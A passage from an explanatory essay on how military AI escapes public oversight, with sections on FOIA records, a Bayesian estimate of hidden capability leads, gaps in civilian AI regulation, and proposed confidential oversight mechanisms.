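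The contracts record what the Pentagon wanted to buy, with dates and prices that don't depend on anyone's memory. They are much less useful for learning how well the systems work, and interviews are better for that. The government also blacked out many passages, and by September OpenAI was the only company whose contract for work on classified networks it had released.

Other requests have gone worse. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in April 2024 for failing to release records about its use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records* (2024). In another case, a journalist argued that the Pentagon had no legal or logical basis for withholding 5,000 documents that it admitted were relevant to a request, according to *Journalist Says Government Can’t Defend Withholding FOIA AI Documents* (Mealey's).

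A lawsuit can also take place mostly in secret. When the labelling company Scale AI sued the Pentagon, the court sealed most of the early filings, including the complaint, so outsiders could see that there was a dispute but not what it was about.

Records requests may soon become less useful. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold "controlled unclassified information", a broad category of sensitive material that isn't secret. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that transparency advocates think this could make the department much harder to scrutinise. The category might include contract documents like those The Intercept obtained.

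### How much a year of silence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a lack of evidence should count. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an agency has a lead in some task. If it does, there is a 30% chance that outsiders will see a sign of it within a year. If it doesn't, assume for now that no misleading sign will appear. After a year with no sign, the probability of a lead is

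(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 15%.

So a year of silence reduces the estimate by only about five percentage points.

How strongly years of silence count against a classified lead depends on whether each year brings a fresh chance to discover it. An agency that hid something well last year will probably hide it well this year. The table compares a case in which every lead has a 30% chance of showing a sign each year with one in which half of all leads never show a sign and the other half have a 60% chance each year. The average chance in the first year is 30% in both cases.

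| Years of silence | Every lead has a 30% chance of showing each year | Half of leads never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 11% |

In the second case, the estimate never falls below 11%, no matter how long the silence lasts. The history of cryptography fits this case better, since GCHQ kept its secret from the public for almost 28 years.

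The analyst also has to allow for misleading signs. If there is a 10% chance of seeing a sign such as a large contract even when there is no lead, seeing one raises the estimate from 20% to 43%, so a lead is still less likely than not. Malware containing an unknown and clearly superior method would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding it were 5% with a lead and 0.1% without one, finding it would raise the estimate from 20% to about 93%. Not finding it would barely change the estimate, because most real leads wouldn't produce it either.

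### What public oversight leaves out

Civilian oversight of AI would be unlikely to find a military lead because most of it doesn't look for one. A World Internet Conference report assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to manage risks from frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report leaves out military uses, and its assessment didn't cover arrangements for classified systems.

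The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general model to civilians in Europe has to follow the Act, but the Act doesn't cover a targeting system that an army builds from that model for its own use.

Military oversight exists, but the public sees little of it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says there has been "minimal transparency" about the use of AI in war. It also warns that industry leaders have a growing role in testing and overseeing products they have a financial stake in.

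Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies setting their own safety standards for military AI. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop modern risk analysis and thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring risk. Starr suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, with a design target a thousand times lower. Elected representatives could debate such numbers. Nobody has published an equivalent for military AI, so even an overseer with full access would have no agreed standard to apply.

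### Remedies and the security objections

The usual objection to more oversight is that it would help enemies. If a rival learned which of its radars the United States could jam, it would change them, and an army could use a published list of a detector's mistakes to work out how to hide its tanks. These are good reasons not to publish technical details, but weaker reasons to keep results from people who already handle secrets.

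**Legislative committees** are an obvious first choice because some of their members can receive classified briefings. Each year, a committee could ask an agency how its best specialised systems and the newest company models scored on the same tests. Written answers would be better than spoken ones because technical results are easily garbled in a hearing, as Senator Warner's disputed account of how Mythos broke into classified systems shows. The intelligence committees already receive secrets at least as sensitive as a test score, which weakens the objection that politicians leak. A greater problem is that the Pentagon can delay its answers, as it did when lawmakers demanded its findings on the Minab school strike.

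**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside government departments. They have staff with security clearances, so they could check the original test records without sharing them widely. But they may lack people who understand machine learning, and their independence is limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

**Cleared outside evaluators** would bring the technical skill. The Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot missile accidents published general lessons about the crews' trust in automation and kept the technical details secret. AI evaluators could do the same by reporting that an agency's detector was better than every public one, without saying on which vehicles or by how much. Security is a more serious concern than with inspectors general, since each additional person with access could leak secrets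 or be targeted by spies. Small teams working on the agency's own computers would reduce this risk. The agency shouldn't choose the test images alone, because it could pick ones that suited its system.

**Reporting by suppliers** already happens, but the reports go to the Pentagon. According to The Intercept, the AI companies' contracts require them to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that new models don't surprise the military. This arrangement rests on the claim that the companies are good at forecasting such risks, which Khlaaf called dubious and dangerous. The companies could send similar reports to a congressional committee, with a list of the special versions they have built and any serious incidents they know of.

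Suppliers can report only what they see, though. Manson told Hendrix that nobody who supplied tools to Maven could see their full use in a classified setting. A company could warn a committee that its model had become very good at writing exploits but might not know that an agency had connected the model to a secret stockpile. The committee would have to combine the company's report with the agency's own.

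Any of these arrangements could also reveal a secret by accident. If an agency reported to overseers only when it had a lead, the act of reporting would be a clue. So would declining to comment after publicly denying earlier leads. Intelligence agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything, whether or not they have something to hide. Confidential oversight could work the same way if every agency filed the same kind of report on the same date each year, even when it had nothing to declare.
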